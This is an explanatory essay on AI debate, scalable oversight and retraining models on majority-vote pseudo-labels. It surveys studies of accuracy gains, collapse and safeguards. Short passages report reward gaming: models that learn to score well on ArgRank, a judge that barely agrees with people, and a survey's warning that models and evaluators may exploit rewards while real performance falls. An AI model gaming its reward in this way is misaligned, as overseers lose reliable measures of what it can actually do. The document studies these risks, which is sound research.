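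Humans can also contribute expert knowledge, but models are catching up. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an influential early experiment, found that people who consulted an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers saw this as an encouraging sign for human supervision. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't.

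That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that were difficult for nonspecialists and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, where a human check is most useful.

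Human raters can also contribute dissent, if the system records it. When 30% of raters reject the popular answer to a physiology question, their ratings may be noise, or they may come from the people who know some physiology. Averaging the ratings hides this difference. Asking the dissenters for their reasons would take little effort, and the developer could use a reason such as "I tried it" to decide what to check.

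Collecting human judgments takes time. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 of them using more than a thousand hours of paid work, or at least nine minutes per judgment. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 68 suitable ones. At ten minutes each, a million judgments would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time for a year. To reduce the human time needed, Irving and colleagues propose having a reward model judge most of the debates, but a reward model can't supply observations that nobody has made.

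Careful checks by experts are scarcer still, so the choice of questions matters. If experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers on which all the models agreed, and 20% were wrong, the true error rate would very likely be between about 17.5% and 22.5%. That is accurate enough to decide whether unanimous answers are fit for training. But the checks would correct only the 200 errors the experts found, and leave the same proportion of errors among the unchecked answers.

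## Training on what the debate concludes

Experts can check only a small share of what a loop produces, so most of the answers it trains on would be unchecked. The harm from wrong answers depends on how training uses them and whether their errors push the model in the same direction.

### One cycle, step by step

The systems that train on debates differ in detail, but one cycle usually runs like this:

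1. The developer draws a batch of questions without answers.
2. Several copies of the current model debate each question, as in the protocol of Du and colleagues.
3. A program takes the answer that most copies hold at the end as the pseudo-label.
4. The program sorts the transcripts by whether they end in the pseudo-label, and keeps some or all of them.
5. Training adjusts the model's weights so that reasoning like the majority's becomes more likely.
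6. The updated model replaces the old copies, and they debate the next batch.

If two of three copies end a debate with the wrong answer, "the tip", and the third ends with "all of it", the program saves the first two transcripts as good examples and the third as a bad one. It sorts them by the majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Samanta and colleagues compared three ways of carrying out step 5. In copying, the model learns to reproduce only the majority's transcripts. In rewarding agreement, the model writes new answers to the same questions and earns a point for each one that matches the stored pseudo-label. Preference training uses both majority and minority transcripts, making the majority's reasoning more likely and the minority's less likely. Samanta and colleagues tried two versions of preference training, one that compares transcripts in pairs and one that treats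 each transcript separately as good or bad.

They trained four small models on 1,500 questions from a benchmark and tested them on 500 others. In each debate, three copies of a model each gave an answer and then revised it once. The table shows how often the group's final vote was right on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

| Model | Before training | Copying | Rewarding agreement | Preference, separate | Preference, in pairs |
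|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 32.4% | 37.1% | 39.0% | 46.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3B | 37.8% | 35.3% | 48.3% | 52.9% | 51.9% |
| Phi-4B | 44.4% | 45.5% | 49.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama-8B | 32.8% | 34.1% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 59.7% |

Copying helped little and made Llama-3B worse. Preference training worked best for three of the four models, probably because it also uses how the losing transcripts differed.

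The paper's summary reports gains of 26.87% on MATH in debate and 21.51% on MathQA for a model working alone. Both figures are percentage-point gains by Llama-8B, which rose from 32.80% to 59.67% on MATH and from 29.67% to 51.18% on MathQA, or by 82% and 72% in relative terms. Llama-8B's gains were the largest on both tests. The other three models gained between 5.5 and 15.1 points on MATH, each with the training method that worked best for it.

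Part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Samanta and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. Before training, Qwen-2B working alone scored 5% on MathQA. Guessing would score about 20%, since the benchmark normally offers five options, so many of the model's answers must have been cut off or unreadable. A model can raise such a score just by learning to finish within the limit. But Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persist without the limit, so this can't be the whole explanation.

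Training in pairs needs a losing transcript, so if all three copies say "the tip", the question drops out of training. Copying would reinforce the myth in that case. The direct damage from training in pairs therefore falls on questions where a minority of copies still has the right answer.

### Repeating the cycle

The loop is meant to produce gains that accumulate over many cycles. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Multiagent Finetuning* that gains don't accumulate when a single model keeps training on the answers its copies agree on. On MATH, accuracy stopped rising after the first cycle and then fell. They attribute this to the model settling on a small range of responses, which leaves less variety for the next debate to draw on.

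Their remedy is to train each model separately on its own output. They start with six copies of one base model. Three are generators, which write the opening answers, and three are critics, which revise the answers in later rounds. Each generator trains only on its own opening answers that match the pseudo-label, so the three can develop different ways of solving problems. Each critic trains on its own transcripts, some in which it held the majority's answer throughout and some in which it began with another answer and switched.

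The researchers ran five cycles with 500 training problems from the three easiest of MATH's five levels. Accuracy on 500 other problems rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the overall gains are probably real, but the change from any single cycle is uncertain. The developer also has to store and run six models instead of one.

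After one cycle, the system also outperformed STaR, an older method that uses known answers to select its training data. But the system's six models also debated during the test, while STaR apparently used one model alone, so the result doesn't show that pseudo-labels are as good as known answers.

In the critics' training data, the program counts every switch to the majority's answer as a successful correction, even if that answer is wrong. If a critic starts with "all of it" and gives in to "the tip", its transcript becomes an example of good criticism. Training could therefore strengthen the conformity that Bertalanič and Fortuna found in ordinary debates.

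Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, aimed instead for one model that no longer needs to debate. They first tried to improve the debates, because smaller models often dropped correct answers for wrong ones that a peer stated confidently. Their prompt tells each debater to look for errors in its own reasoning and criticize exactly two of its peers. A debater that changes its answer must add a reasoning step that no debater has used yet. During training, the model earns two points for matching the debate's answer and up to half a point each for correct formatting and brevity.

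They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After one cycle, accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems designed to trip models up, rose by an average of 8.92 percentage points. Each trained model working alone also beat a debate among three untrained ones on that benchmark, by an average of 2.4 points. Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell by 2.4 points on GSM8K, an easier school mathematics test, and the two smallest Qwen models' scores fell slightly on a science test.

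Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lost accuracy after the second training cycle. Srivastava and colleagues linked the loss to highly random sampling, which let the models drift far from their original behavior. Lowering the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced the drift by a third and recovered up to 76% of the lost performance.

The paper describes its method as free of ground truth, but the method stops when performance on a validation set no longer improves. If performance here means accuracy on questions with known answers, as it usually does, the developer still needs some ground truth to know when to stop.

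### A toy model of retraining

A toy model shows why the same procedure can both help and harm. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability *p*. The developer draws two samples at a time, discards them if they disagree, and trains on them if they agree. Both samples are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². If the trained model reproduces the answers it was trained on in the same proportions, its new probability of being right is

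*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

This squares the odds in favor of the right answer in every cycle. Odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4, then 81 to 16, while odds of 2 to 3 fall just as quickly.

| Cycles completed | Right answer starts at 60% | Right answer starts at 40% | Two samples agree (both cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 57% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 72% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 93% |

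The last column is the same whether training makes the model more or less accurate, so a developer who tracks only agreement can't tell which is happening.

Average accuracy can hide the damage too. In the earlier example with one misleading question in five, two cycles of the toy model would raise overall accuracy from 68% to 76% and then to almost 80%, while right answers to the misleading questions would fall from 20% of samples to 6% and then to 0.4%. The loop reaches the same 80% ceiling as a large majority vote, but a vote leaves the model's occasional right answers intact. After retraining, the next debate on a misleading question would almost never include a dissenter with the right answer.

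### From early gains to collapse

Results from real training are more mixed. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a model samples many answers to each question and trains toward the most frequent one, called the pseudo-label. The method involves no debate, so the results concern only the pseudo-labels and the retraining. They tested five small models on six benchmarks, with 32 samples per question, and measured accuracy at the end of training. The standard version of the method raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in four. In the other three, training collapsed before it finished.

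The table shows accuracy, before and after training, on MATH-500, where the model has to write its own answer, and on the multiple-choice mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro.

| Model | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
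| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapse |

Llama started at about the same accuracy on both tests, but gained 17 points on one and collapsed on the other. This fits the earlier finding that models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when they choose from a fixed list.

However, the toy model doesn't explain the fall from 39.5% to 10.9%. If training only made the model certain of its most frequent answer to each question, its final accuracy would be the share of questions on which that answer was right. For a model that starts at 39.5%, that share is very unlikely to be as low as 10.9%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that always chose the same letter would score close to 10.9%. Training may have taught the model a habit like this, which it applied to all the questions.

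In another run, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 for up to 240 passes. The share of samples that gave the most frequent answer climbed toward 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Because the model started with such low accuracy, nearly all its pseudo-labels were wrong from the beginning, and it had little accuracy to lose. The MMLU-Pro result is therefore better evidence that training can destroy an ability the model had.

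More samples would not have helped. Wang and colleagues prove that, for questions with two possible answers, extra samples make a wrong majority more likely when each sample is more likely to be wrong than right, as extra voters do in Condorcet's setting. The label in this case could have been right only by luck, which becomes less likely with more samples.

Other groups have also seen models improve and then collapse when trained on agreement among their own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites several examples, including experiments by Shafayat and colleagues (2025). A developer with a test set could keep the best version from before the collapse. The loop has no test set, so Wang and colleagues are right to report only the final version.

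### Why wrong labels can still teach

Samanta and colleagues found that, before training, debates among copies of Llama-8B reached the right answer on about a third of MATH problems. Training on the pseudo-labels from these debates raised accuracy to almost 60%, even though roughly two thirds of the labels were probably wrong. Learning to finish within the token limit may explain some of that rise, but Wilson and colleagues offer a more interesting explanation.

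The toy model treats each question separately. A real model uses the same weights for every question, and each training step combines the updates from a whole batch. In the models Wilson and colleagues measured, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. The rest came from the other questions in the batch. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they push the weights in a common direction.

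Suppose correct labels would move the model one unit per question in a useful direction, and each wrong label adds an error of five units. In a batch of 400 questions with 100 wrong labels, the useful movement adds up to 400 units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, leaving about 50 units (5 × √100). If they all point the same way, they add up to 500 units, more than the useful movement.

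Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by calculating two updates from the same set of answers, one using majority labels and the other true labels. They compared the directions of the two updates on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. After correcting for sampling noise, they got 1 for all five models, within the margin of error. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update based on majority labels still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

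They also corrupted true labels on purpose. The number of errors mattered much less than whether the errors followed a pattern. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the direction unchanged. Flipping 20% by a shared rule, which mislabeled the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, reduced the score to 0.29. Flipping about 31% by that rule reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the truth.

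Then they trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on the same mathematical questions, one with majority labels and the other with true ones. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. After training on majority labels, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected from new samples alone. This can't happen in the toy model, where training on one question doesn't affect the answers to others.

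True labels still worked better. The table gives the results on all of MATH-500.

| Training labels | Gain for one answer | Gain for a vote of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Training on majority labels produced about nine tenths of the gain for single answers but only about a quarter of the gain for the vote. This seriously limits the loop, because the vote supplies the labels for the next cycle.

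Wilson and colleagues caution that they trained only one model, for a short time, and that Qwen models have improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Over nine training steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The researchers expect majority labels to fail where many people share a misconception, or where the model returns to the same questions until its errors on them add up.

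The collapse that Wang and colleagues recorded occurred under the last of those conditions, because the model saw the same 30 problems repeatedly. The two studies are therefore compatible. A model can learn from fresh, varied questions even when many labels are wrong, if its errors on them are unrelated. The tongue map is a less promising case. If a model's errors come from a general tendency to repeat the most common textbook claim, that tendency affects its answers in physiology, history and law, and the wrong labels all reinforce it.

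### Withholding labels from weak majorities

The simplest safeguard is not to train on a pseudo-label when the vote was close. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that a common training method makes weak majorities especially influential. It compares each answer's reward with the average for all the samples on that question. If a share *f* of the samples matches the pseudo-label, each matching answer gets a push of

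√((1 − *f*) / *f*)

The push is 0.5 when *f* is 80% and 2 when *f* is 20%, so each sample of an answer that barely wins a scattered vote is reinforced four times as strongly as each sample of an answer with broad support.

Yan and colleagues assign a pseudo-label only if the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and is more than 12.5 percentage points ahead of the next. With 64 samples, that means at least 24 votes and a lead of more than eight. If no answer qualifies, the model gets no positive example, but it can still learn from negative ones. Training penalizes an answer if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and comes from samples in which the model's choice of words was more uncertain than average.

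With 32 samples per question, the selective method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary majority labels. Most of the difference comes from one benchmark, Minerva, where accuracy reached 41.6% with the selective method but peaked at 14.5% with ordinary labels and then fell. On the other four, the selective method's average advantage was 2.8 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, its average advantage across all five was 1.6 points, but it scored 2.1 points lower on Minerva.

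Wang and colleagues keep the labels from close votes but make smaller updates from them. They also store answers on which all the samples once agreed, and retrain on those answers if the majority later changes. With these measures, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, whereas the standard method lowered it to 10.9%. Much of the damage can evidently be avoided without known answers, but the same model still collapsed on AIME 2025.

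Neither method catches a confident mistake. Suppose 60 of 64 samples answer "the tip" and four answer "all of it". The first answer is a myth, but it has 94% of the votes and a large lead, so it passes both of Yan and colleagues' tests. The right answer has 6%, and training will penalize it if the model sounds hesitant when giving it.

### Checking answers before training on them

A check from outside the model can overrule a majority vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to the vote that picks the training label. For each sampled solution, a language model writes a short program that redoes the calculation, and a computer runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as more than one vote. In the setting that worked best for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it counts as five. With that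 weight, if 45 of 64 samples give the same wrong answer and fail the check, and 12 give the right answer and pass, the right answer wins by 60 votes to 45.

This method did better than ordinary majority labels for all five models tested on each of three mathematical benchmarks. The average gain per model was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The check changed the pseudo-label on 5% to 13% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Models that wrote their own checks also did better than with ordinary majority labels, though by less, so the gain did not depend on help from a more capable model.

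The stage at which the model used the tool also mattered. When Liao and colleagues let the model run code while solving the problems, and trained it on the majority answer as before, accuracy fell. Mistakes in using the tool mixed with mistakes in reasoning, and the training reinforced both.

The effect was largest on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one, A says that B is a knave, and B says that one of them is a knight and the other a knave. The solution is that A is the knave and B is the knight. The model solved 52.1% of such puzzles before training, 48.6% after training on majority labels, and 78.5% after training on checked labels. Here the tool was a logic solver, which can solve the whole puzzle once someone has translated it correctly, so the checked labels came close to ground truth.

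The mathematical checks were much less reliable. They classified solutions correctly only about 73% to 75% of the time, because the model writing the checking programs often misread the solution. Discarding every answer that failed the check therefore worked less well than giving extra weight to those that passed. When a very weak model wrote the programs, the pseudo-labels were less stable than those from a plain vote.

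The toy model shows how good a check needs to be. Suppose the developer applies it to each pair of matching answers, and right answers pass *k* times as often as wrong ones. Each cycle then squares the odds and multiplies them by *k*. Without a check, the right answer has to start above 50% to win. With one, it only has to start above

1 / (1 + *k*)

If right answers pass twice as often as wrong ones, the threshold falls to one third. If they pass nine times as often, it falls to 10%. Even a mediocre check can therefore let many right answers win that would otherwise lose a vote. But if only 2% of samples say that all of the tongue tastes sugar, right answers would have to pass more than 49 times as often as wrong ones, and no short program can check that claim.

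Liu and colleagues, whose theory explains how a good private critique can improve a debate, avoid the problem by training on math problems with known answers. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. A program then puts two of them into a new prompt, chosen either at random or to represent the two most common answers, and asks the model to examine both and decide on an answer. Training rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones in both rounds, so the model is not rewarded for a wrong consensus. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, did better both in debates and alone than models trained on the same problems without the debate step.

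Training with known answers can still miss some errors. The method leaves out problems on which all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, because identical rewards provide no comparison to learn from. If all eight repeat the same misconception, checking them against the known answer exposes the error, but training doesn't use it. Correcting the model would require a worked solution from another source.

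### Human labels and the missing experiment

People could supply some of the labels in such a loop, and the findings of Wilson and colleagues suggest that raters' shared preferences would be more dangerous than their random mistakes. They prove that flipping a share ε of correct labels at random shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its original size without changing its direction. Raters who carelessly mislabel 20% of answers would therefore slow the useful part of learning by 40%. A reward for length alone, however, scored −0.42 on the direction scale, so a group of raters who simply liked long answers would push the model away from the truth.

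The study also tested a ready-made reward model, which is the closest it comes to human feedback. On mathematical problems, the reward model's update scored 0.98, close to the direction of true labels but measurably different. The remaining error was systematic, so larger batches would not cancel it. The gap might be larger in subjects where raters can't recognize a right answer.

The toy model gives a rough idea of how many human labels a loop would need. Suppose again that the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, and that in every cycle people who are right 90% of the time supply a fixed share of the training answers to that question. If they supply 10% of the answers, the right answer still declines, settling at about 10% of the model's samples. If they supply 20%, it recovers and passes one half in the third cycle. In this model, people have to label the question itself in every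 cycle. What a model learns from other questions might reduce the labeling needed in practice, but nobody has measured by how much for a belief that most models share.

No published experiment appears to have combined debate, human feedback and retraining over several cycles. Subramaniam and colleagues ran five cycles of debate and retraining, but without human feedback. Srivastava and colleagues and Samanta and colleagues also took their labels from the debaters, while Liu and colleagues took theirs from an answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a solver against a critic, but the judge was a weaker model. In the studies by Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues, people judged the debates, but the debaters were not retrained on the verdicts.

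A useful trial would need questions whose answers the researchers know but hide from the loop, including misleading ones like the question about the tongue. After each cycle, the researchers would measure accuracy and how often all the models agree on a wrong answer, separately for ordinary and misleading questions. They would also need to run the loop without debate, using majority labels and the same human feedback, to see whether debate helps. Nearly all the evidence on repeated cycles so far comes from small models and mathematical problems, where a model's mistakes are least likely to follow a common pattern.

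## From better answers to general intelligence

Even if every cycle of debate and retraining produced a model that made fewer mistakes than the one before, the result could still be far from general intelligence. The retraining experiments mostly raised scores on mathematics tests, while a general system would also have to do work that nobody has written a test for. People also mean different things when they connect debate with general intelligence, and evidence for one version of the claim may have no bearing on another.

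### Versions of the claim

Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, suggests that a group of cooperating AI systems can do more than any of its members, and that it may make sense to treat the whole group as one AGI. He compares this with the way humans overtook chimpanzees. No single human was clever enough to take over the world, but millions of humans built up a culture that made them far more capable together.

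Each member of Ngo's collective is already generally intelligent. He explains how general intelligence could become more powerful once it exists, but not how to build it. He also gives a reason to prefer a single system. The parts of one network develop together and fit each other closely, so he expects a person with a brain twice the normal size to be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A group is more flexible, since it can redesign how its members work together, including the rules of their debates.

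*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a "patchwork AGI" made of many narrower agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) with complementary skills, so no single agent has to be general. The agents divide up the work and trade services, and debate plays little part.

Debate matters much more to Bricman and colleagues, who hope that a model trained by arguing with itself could learn to reason better than people do. Chang expects coordinated models to surpass any single one. He has revised the preface of his booklet to answer criticism from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The website of Chang's Artificial General Intelligence Lab lists debate, memory and validation as the means to turn language models from stores of patterns into systems that reason reflectively. If such a system succeeded, researchers would still have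 to find out which of the three was responsible.

Michael (2024), in *Collective Intelligence, Multi-Agent Debate, & AGI*, an essay from the venture capital firm Compound, asks whether debate is a possible answer for AGI and perhaps for superintelligence. The essay shows that investors are also interested in the idea, but it isn't evidence that debate can lead to either.

### The analogy with science

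Scientists are biased too, but science still makes progress, partly because scientists criticize each other. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain this by proposing that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Someone reasoning alone tends to collect support for what they already believe, but the same habit is useful in an argument, where each side looks for the best reasons for its own view and for faults in the other side's reasons.

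Bricman and colleagues want to reproduce this on purpose by having one model argue for each position in turn with equal skill. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also draws on Mercier and Sperber, and on research showing that diverse groups solve problems better, particularly when their members really disagree.

The theory requires listeners who accept only good arguments. Copies of GPT-4o showed only a modest ability to do this when they read each other's reasoning. Copies of one model also have no separate experience to report, whereas people in an argument have usually seen and done different things, so their objections can include observations that the other side lacks.

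Scientists also settle disputes by measuring. In 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to find out how far its gravity bent their light. A calculation based on Newton's theory gave about 0.9 arcseconds, and Einstein's theory gave about 1.75. Physicists needed argument to work out what each theory predicted and therefore what to photograph, but more argument would not have told them which prediction was right.

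### When checking is easier than finding

Another argument for the ambitious claim is that models can recognize a good answer more easily than they can produce one. If so, they could select answers better than those they usually produce, train on them, and repeat. Bricman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a salesman who has to visit several cities. With 20 cities there are roughly 60 million billion possible round trips, but measuring one just means adding up 20 distances.

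How easily a route can be checked depends on the question. It is easy to check that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometers, but nobody knows a comparably easy way to check that it is the shortest. Debate helps here because an opponent could refute a claim that a route is the shortest by producing a shorter one. If the opponent finds none, though, the claim may be true or the opponent may not have searched well enough.

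Bricman and colleagues' system looks for positions that nobody can coherently challenge, but they admit that such a position need not be true. They conclude that even with perfect engineering and unlimited computing power, a machine could not deliver certain knowledge on demand. Some debates might never end, and people could trust the machine's conclusions only as far as they already trusted the machine.

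For remembered facts, checking an answer may be no easier than producing it, because a model uses the same memory for both. Where checking is easy, a developer can draw many answers from one model and keep those that pass, instead of using debate.

### Self-play without a referee

Bricman and colleagues describe how debate might improve a model's reasoning step by step. At first, the model debates opponents that reason only as well as it does. By luck, some of its arguments are a little better than usual and win, and training makes such arguments more common. Since the opponents are copies of the same model, they improve too, so winning the next round takes even better arguments. AlphaGo and its successors improved at Go in much the same way.

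In Go, however, the rules decide who won. Bricman and colleagues had to build a substitute, which they named ArgRank. It works as follows:

1. A language model estimates how strongly each statement in the debate supports or contradicts every other statement.
2. PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, gives a high rating to statements that other highly rated statements support.
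3. Each side's score is the average rating of its statements.

ArgRank therefore rewards statements that support each other, as "Sweetness is at the tip", "schoolbooks print a map of the tongue" and "people lick sweets with the tip" do quite well. Some debates also included neutral statements that stood in for observations, but the system generated those too.

The team tested ArgRank on 35 debates written mostly by ChatGPT. ArgRank picked the same winner as a majority of three human judges 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A method in which a person translated the arguments into formal logic and decided which premises to prefer reached 80%. Larger models did not help with the first step. When Bricman and colleagues asked models of several sizes to tell valid inferences from fallacies that resemble them, the largest did no better than chance.

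After training, the debating model beat its original version in 59% of 64 debates. If the two were equally good, the trained model would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If ArgRank chose the winners, as it did during training, even a real improvement would mean only that the model had learned to score well on a measure that barely agrees with human judgments. The models were small by today's standards, and Bricman and colleagues call the work exploratory. The results don't support the hope of superhuman reasoning, but they don't rule it out either.

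A better judge would not solve a deeper problem, which Bricman and colleagues acknowledge. The model in step 1 learned from human text which statements support each other, so it can't be expected to judge knowledge that no human has had. Bricman and colleagues consider using a smaller debate to judge each pair of statements, but that debate would need a judge too. They also consider extracting knowledge from a model's internal activity, and suggest that future models might acquire new knowledge by intervening in the world and observing the results.

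A later program called MuZero mastered Go, chess and shogi without being told the rules. But the rules still determined whether each training game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and MuZero learned from those results.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey ways models might keep improving as people supervise them less. They sort these into five levels. At the lowest level, people judge each answer. The second level uses reusable evaluators built from human judgments, the third uses rewards that need no human evaluation, and at the fourth the models generate tasks and environments themselves. At the highest level, the models, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together, which the survey treats as an ideal.

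The proposed loop is at the lowest level when people choose between answers, and at the third when the models' agreement supplies the reward. The third level also includes rewards from a game's outcome, a running program or a proof checker, so the levels don't measure reliability, as Yang, Fu and colleagues stress. Reliability depends on how much independent evidence supports a reward. As that evidence shrinks, they expect more correlated errors and more exploitation of the reward. In the most autonomous systems, models and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance by any outside standard stagnates or falls.

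### What fixed data can yield

A more general objection is that models trained on a fixed body of text can't learn anything about the world by talking to each other, because talk adds no information. Information theory contains an exact version of this idea. Let *X* be a fact about the world, *D* all the text that the models learned from, and *A* the answer they finally give. If the answer depends on the fact only through the text, apart from random choices that have nothing to do with the fact, then

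*I*(*X*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula, called the data-processing inequality, means that no processing of the text can produce an answer that carries more information about the fact than the text does.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the only evidence of the result is a note that is right 90% of the time. The toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the note removes about 0.53 bits of it. Models that read the note couldn't name the result correctly more than 90% of the time on average, no matter how many of them debated it or for how long.

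The argument from differing biases is partly sound. The limit applies to all the text taken together, so a group can do better than any one member could alone. Suppose three witnesses wrote separate notes, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, and each of three models read a different note. A majority vote of the models would be right 97% of the time.

Retraining models on their own conclusions can lose information about a fact but can't add any, because each new model learns about the fact only through the previous ones. A measurement or a rater's firsthand observation can add information because it depends on the fact directly, not through earlier models.

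However, the inequality leaves out the effort of reasoning. It describes what a reasoner with unlimited computation could extract from the text, and real models extract much less. The product of two large primes contains all the information about its factors, but finding them may be infeasible. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but after thousands of years of play, people still hadn't worked out most of those moves. AlphaZero started with the rules, played itself, and surpassed every human player. Its games added no information about Go in the sense of the inequality, so the inequality doesn't show that self-improvement is impossible.

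Whether models can reach the right answer therefore depends on whether the text they have read implies it and whether they can work it out. Mathematics is the most favorable subject, because theorems follow from axioms that the models have already read. Models can also correct many errors about the world this way. Historians usually trace the tongue map to a misreading of a German study from 1901, which had found only small differences in sensitivity across the tongue. A model that has read a good account of that study could work out that the map is wrong, and a debate might bring up that account.

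Reasoning cannot recover how many people crossed a bridge last Tuesday if nobody counted them. The laws of physics probably imply the boiling point of a compound that nobody has made, but calculating it accurately may take longer than making a sample and heating it.

Bricman and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that their keys are on the ledge. The only good objection would be a ledge without keys, and the way to search for that objection is to look at the ledge. Searching for objections leads to the truth here because the search includes an observation. Two debaters who didn't look could agree that the keys were on the ledge, find no flaw in each other's reasoning, and be wrong.

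Much ordinary human work requires gathering new information. A nurse has to find out where a patient hurts, and a mechanic has to see whether a part fits. Better reasoning would help both, but a system that could only reason from existing text couldn't do either job.

### Argument inside one model

Some of the best evidence that argument helps reasoning comes from models working alone. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Kim, Lai and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built from the same base models. The researchers gave all the models 8,262 problems and used another language model to look for signs of conversation in their reasoning.

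DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to a different perspective. QwQ-32B was 29 points more likely than its counterpart to set conflicting views against each other. These comparisons adjust for the reasoning models' longer answers.

To test whether such habits improve accuracy, the researchers used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies words like "Oh!" in conversation, then strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4, the player can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

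| Pattern of surprise | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

With the pattern strengthened, the model also checked its results against the target almost six more times per puzzle. In their statistical analysis, the researchers attributed roughly a fifth of the gain to more checking and planning, and treated the rest as a direct effect of strengthening the pattern. They chose this pattern partly because it marks surprise, which is a useful reaction to a sum that comes out wrong. Strengthening random conversational patterns produced a much smaller gain, about four points more than strengthening patterns unrelated to conversation.

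Kim, Lai and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown. Nine tenths of the reward was for a correct answer and one tenth for the right format, with nothing for conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-and-answer exchanges and conflicts between approaches became more common, but attempts to reconcile those approaches hardly increased.

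Other models first learned from examples written as either dialogues between several characters or monologues, with the same problems and correct answers in both. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue model solved about 38% of the puzzles and the monologue model 28%. A model that began without examples eventually caught up with the dialogue model. With a different 3-billion-parameter model, the dialogue version still led by 40% to 18% after 150 steps. The researchers note that the models were small and the tasks simple.

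The result partly supports Mercier and Sperber's idea, since arguing seems to be a useful way to search for an answer and catch mistakes. It supports the proposed loop less, because the model was rewarded for correct answers, which a program can check in a Countdown puzzle. The model therefore learned to argue in whatever way led to right answers. If the voices had been rewarded for agreeing instead, nothing would have penalized them for agreeing on a wrong sum.

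Like copies of a model with assigned roles, the voices share a single set of weights, so they differ in manner but not in what they have learned. Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the written reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. For a developer, it matters more in practice that one model can learn to argue with itself, which may partly explain why models that reconsider alone often do as well as models that debate each other.

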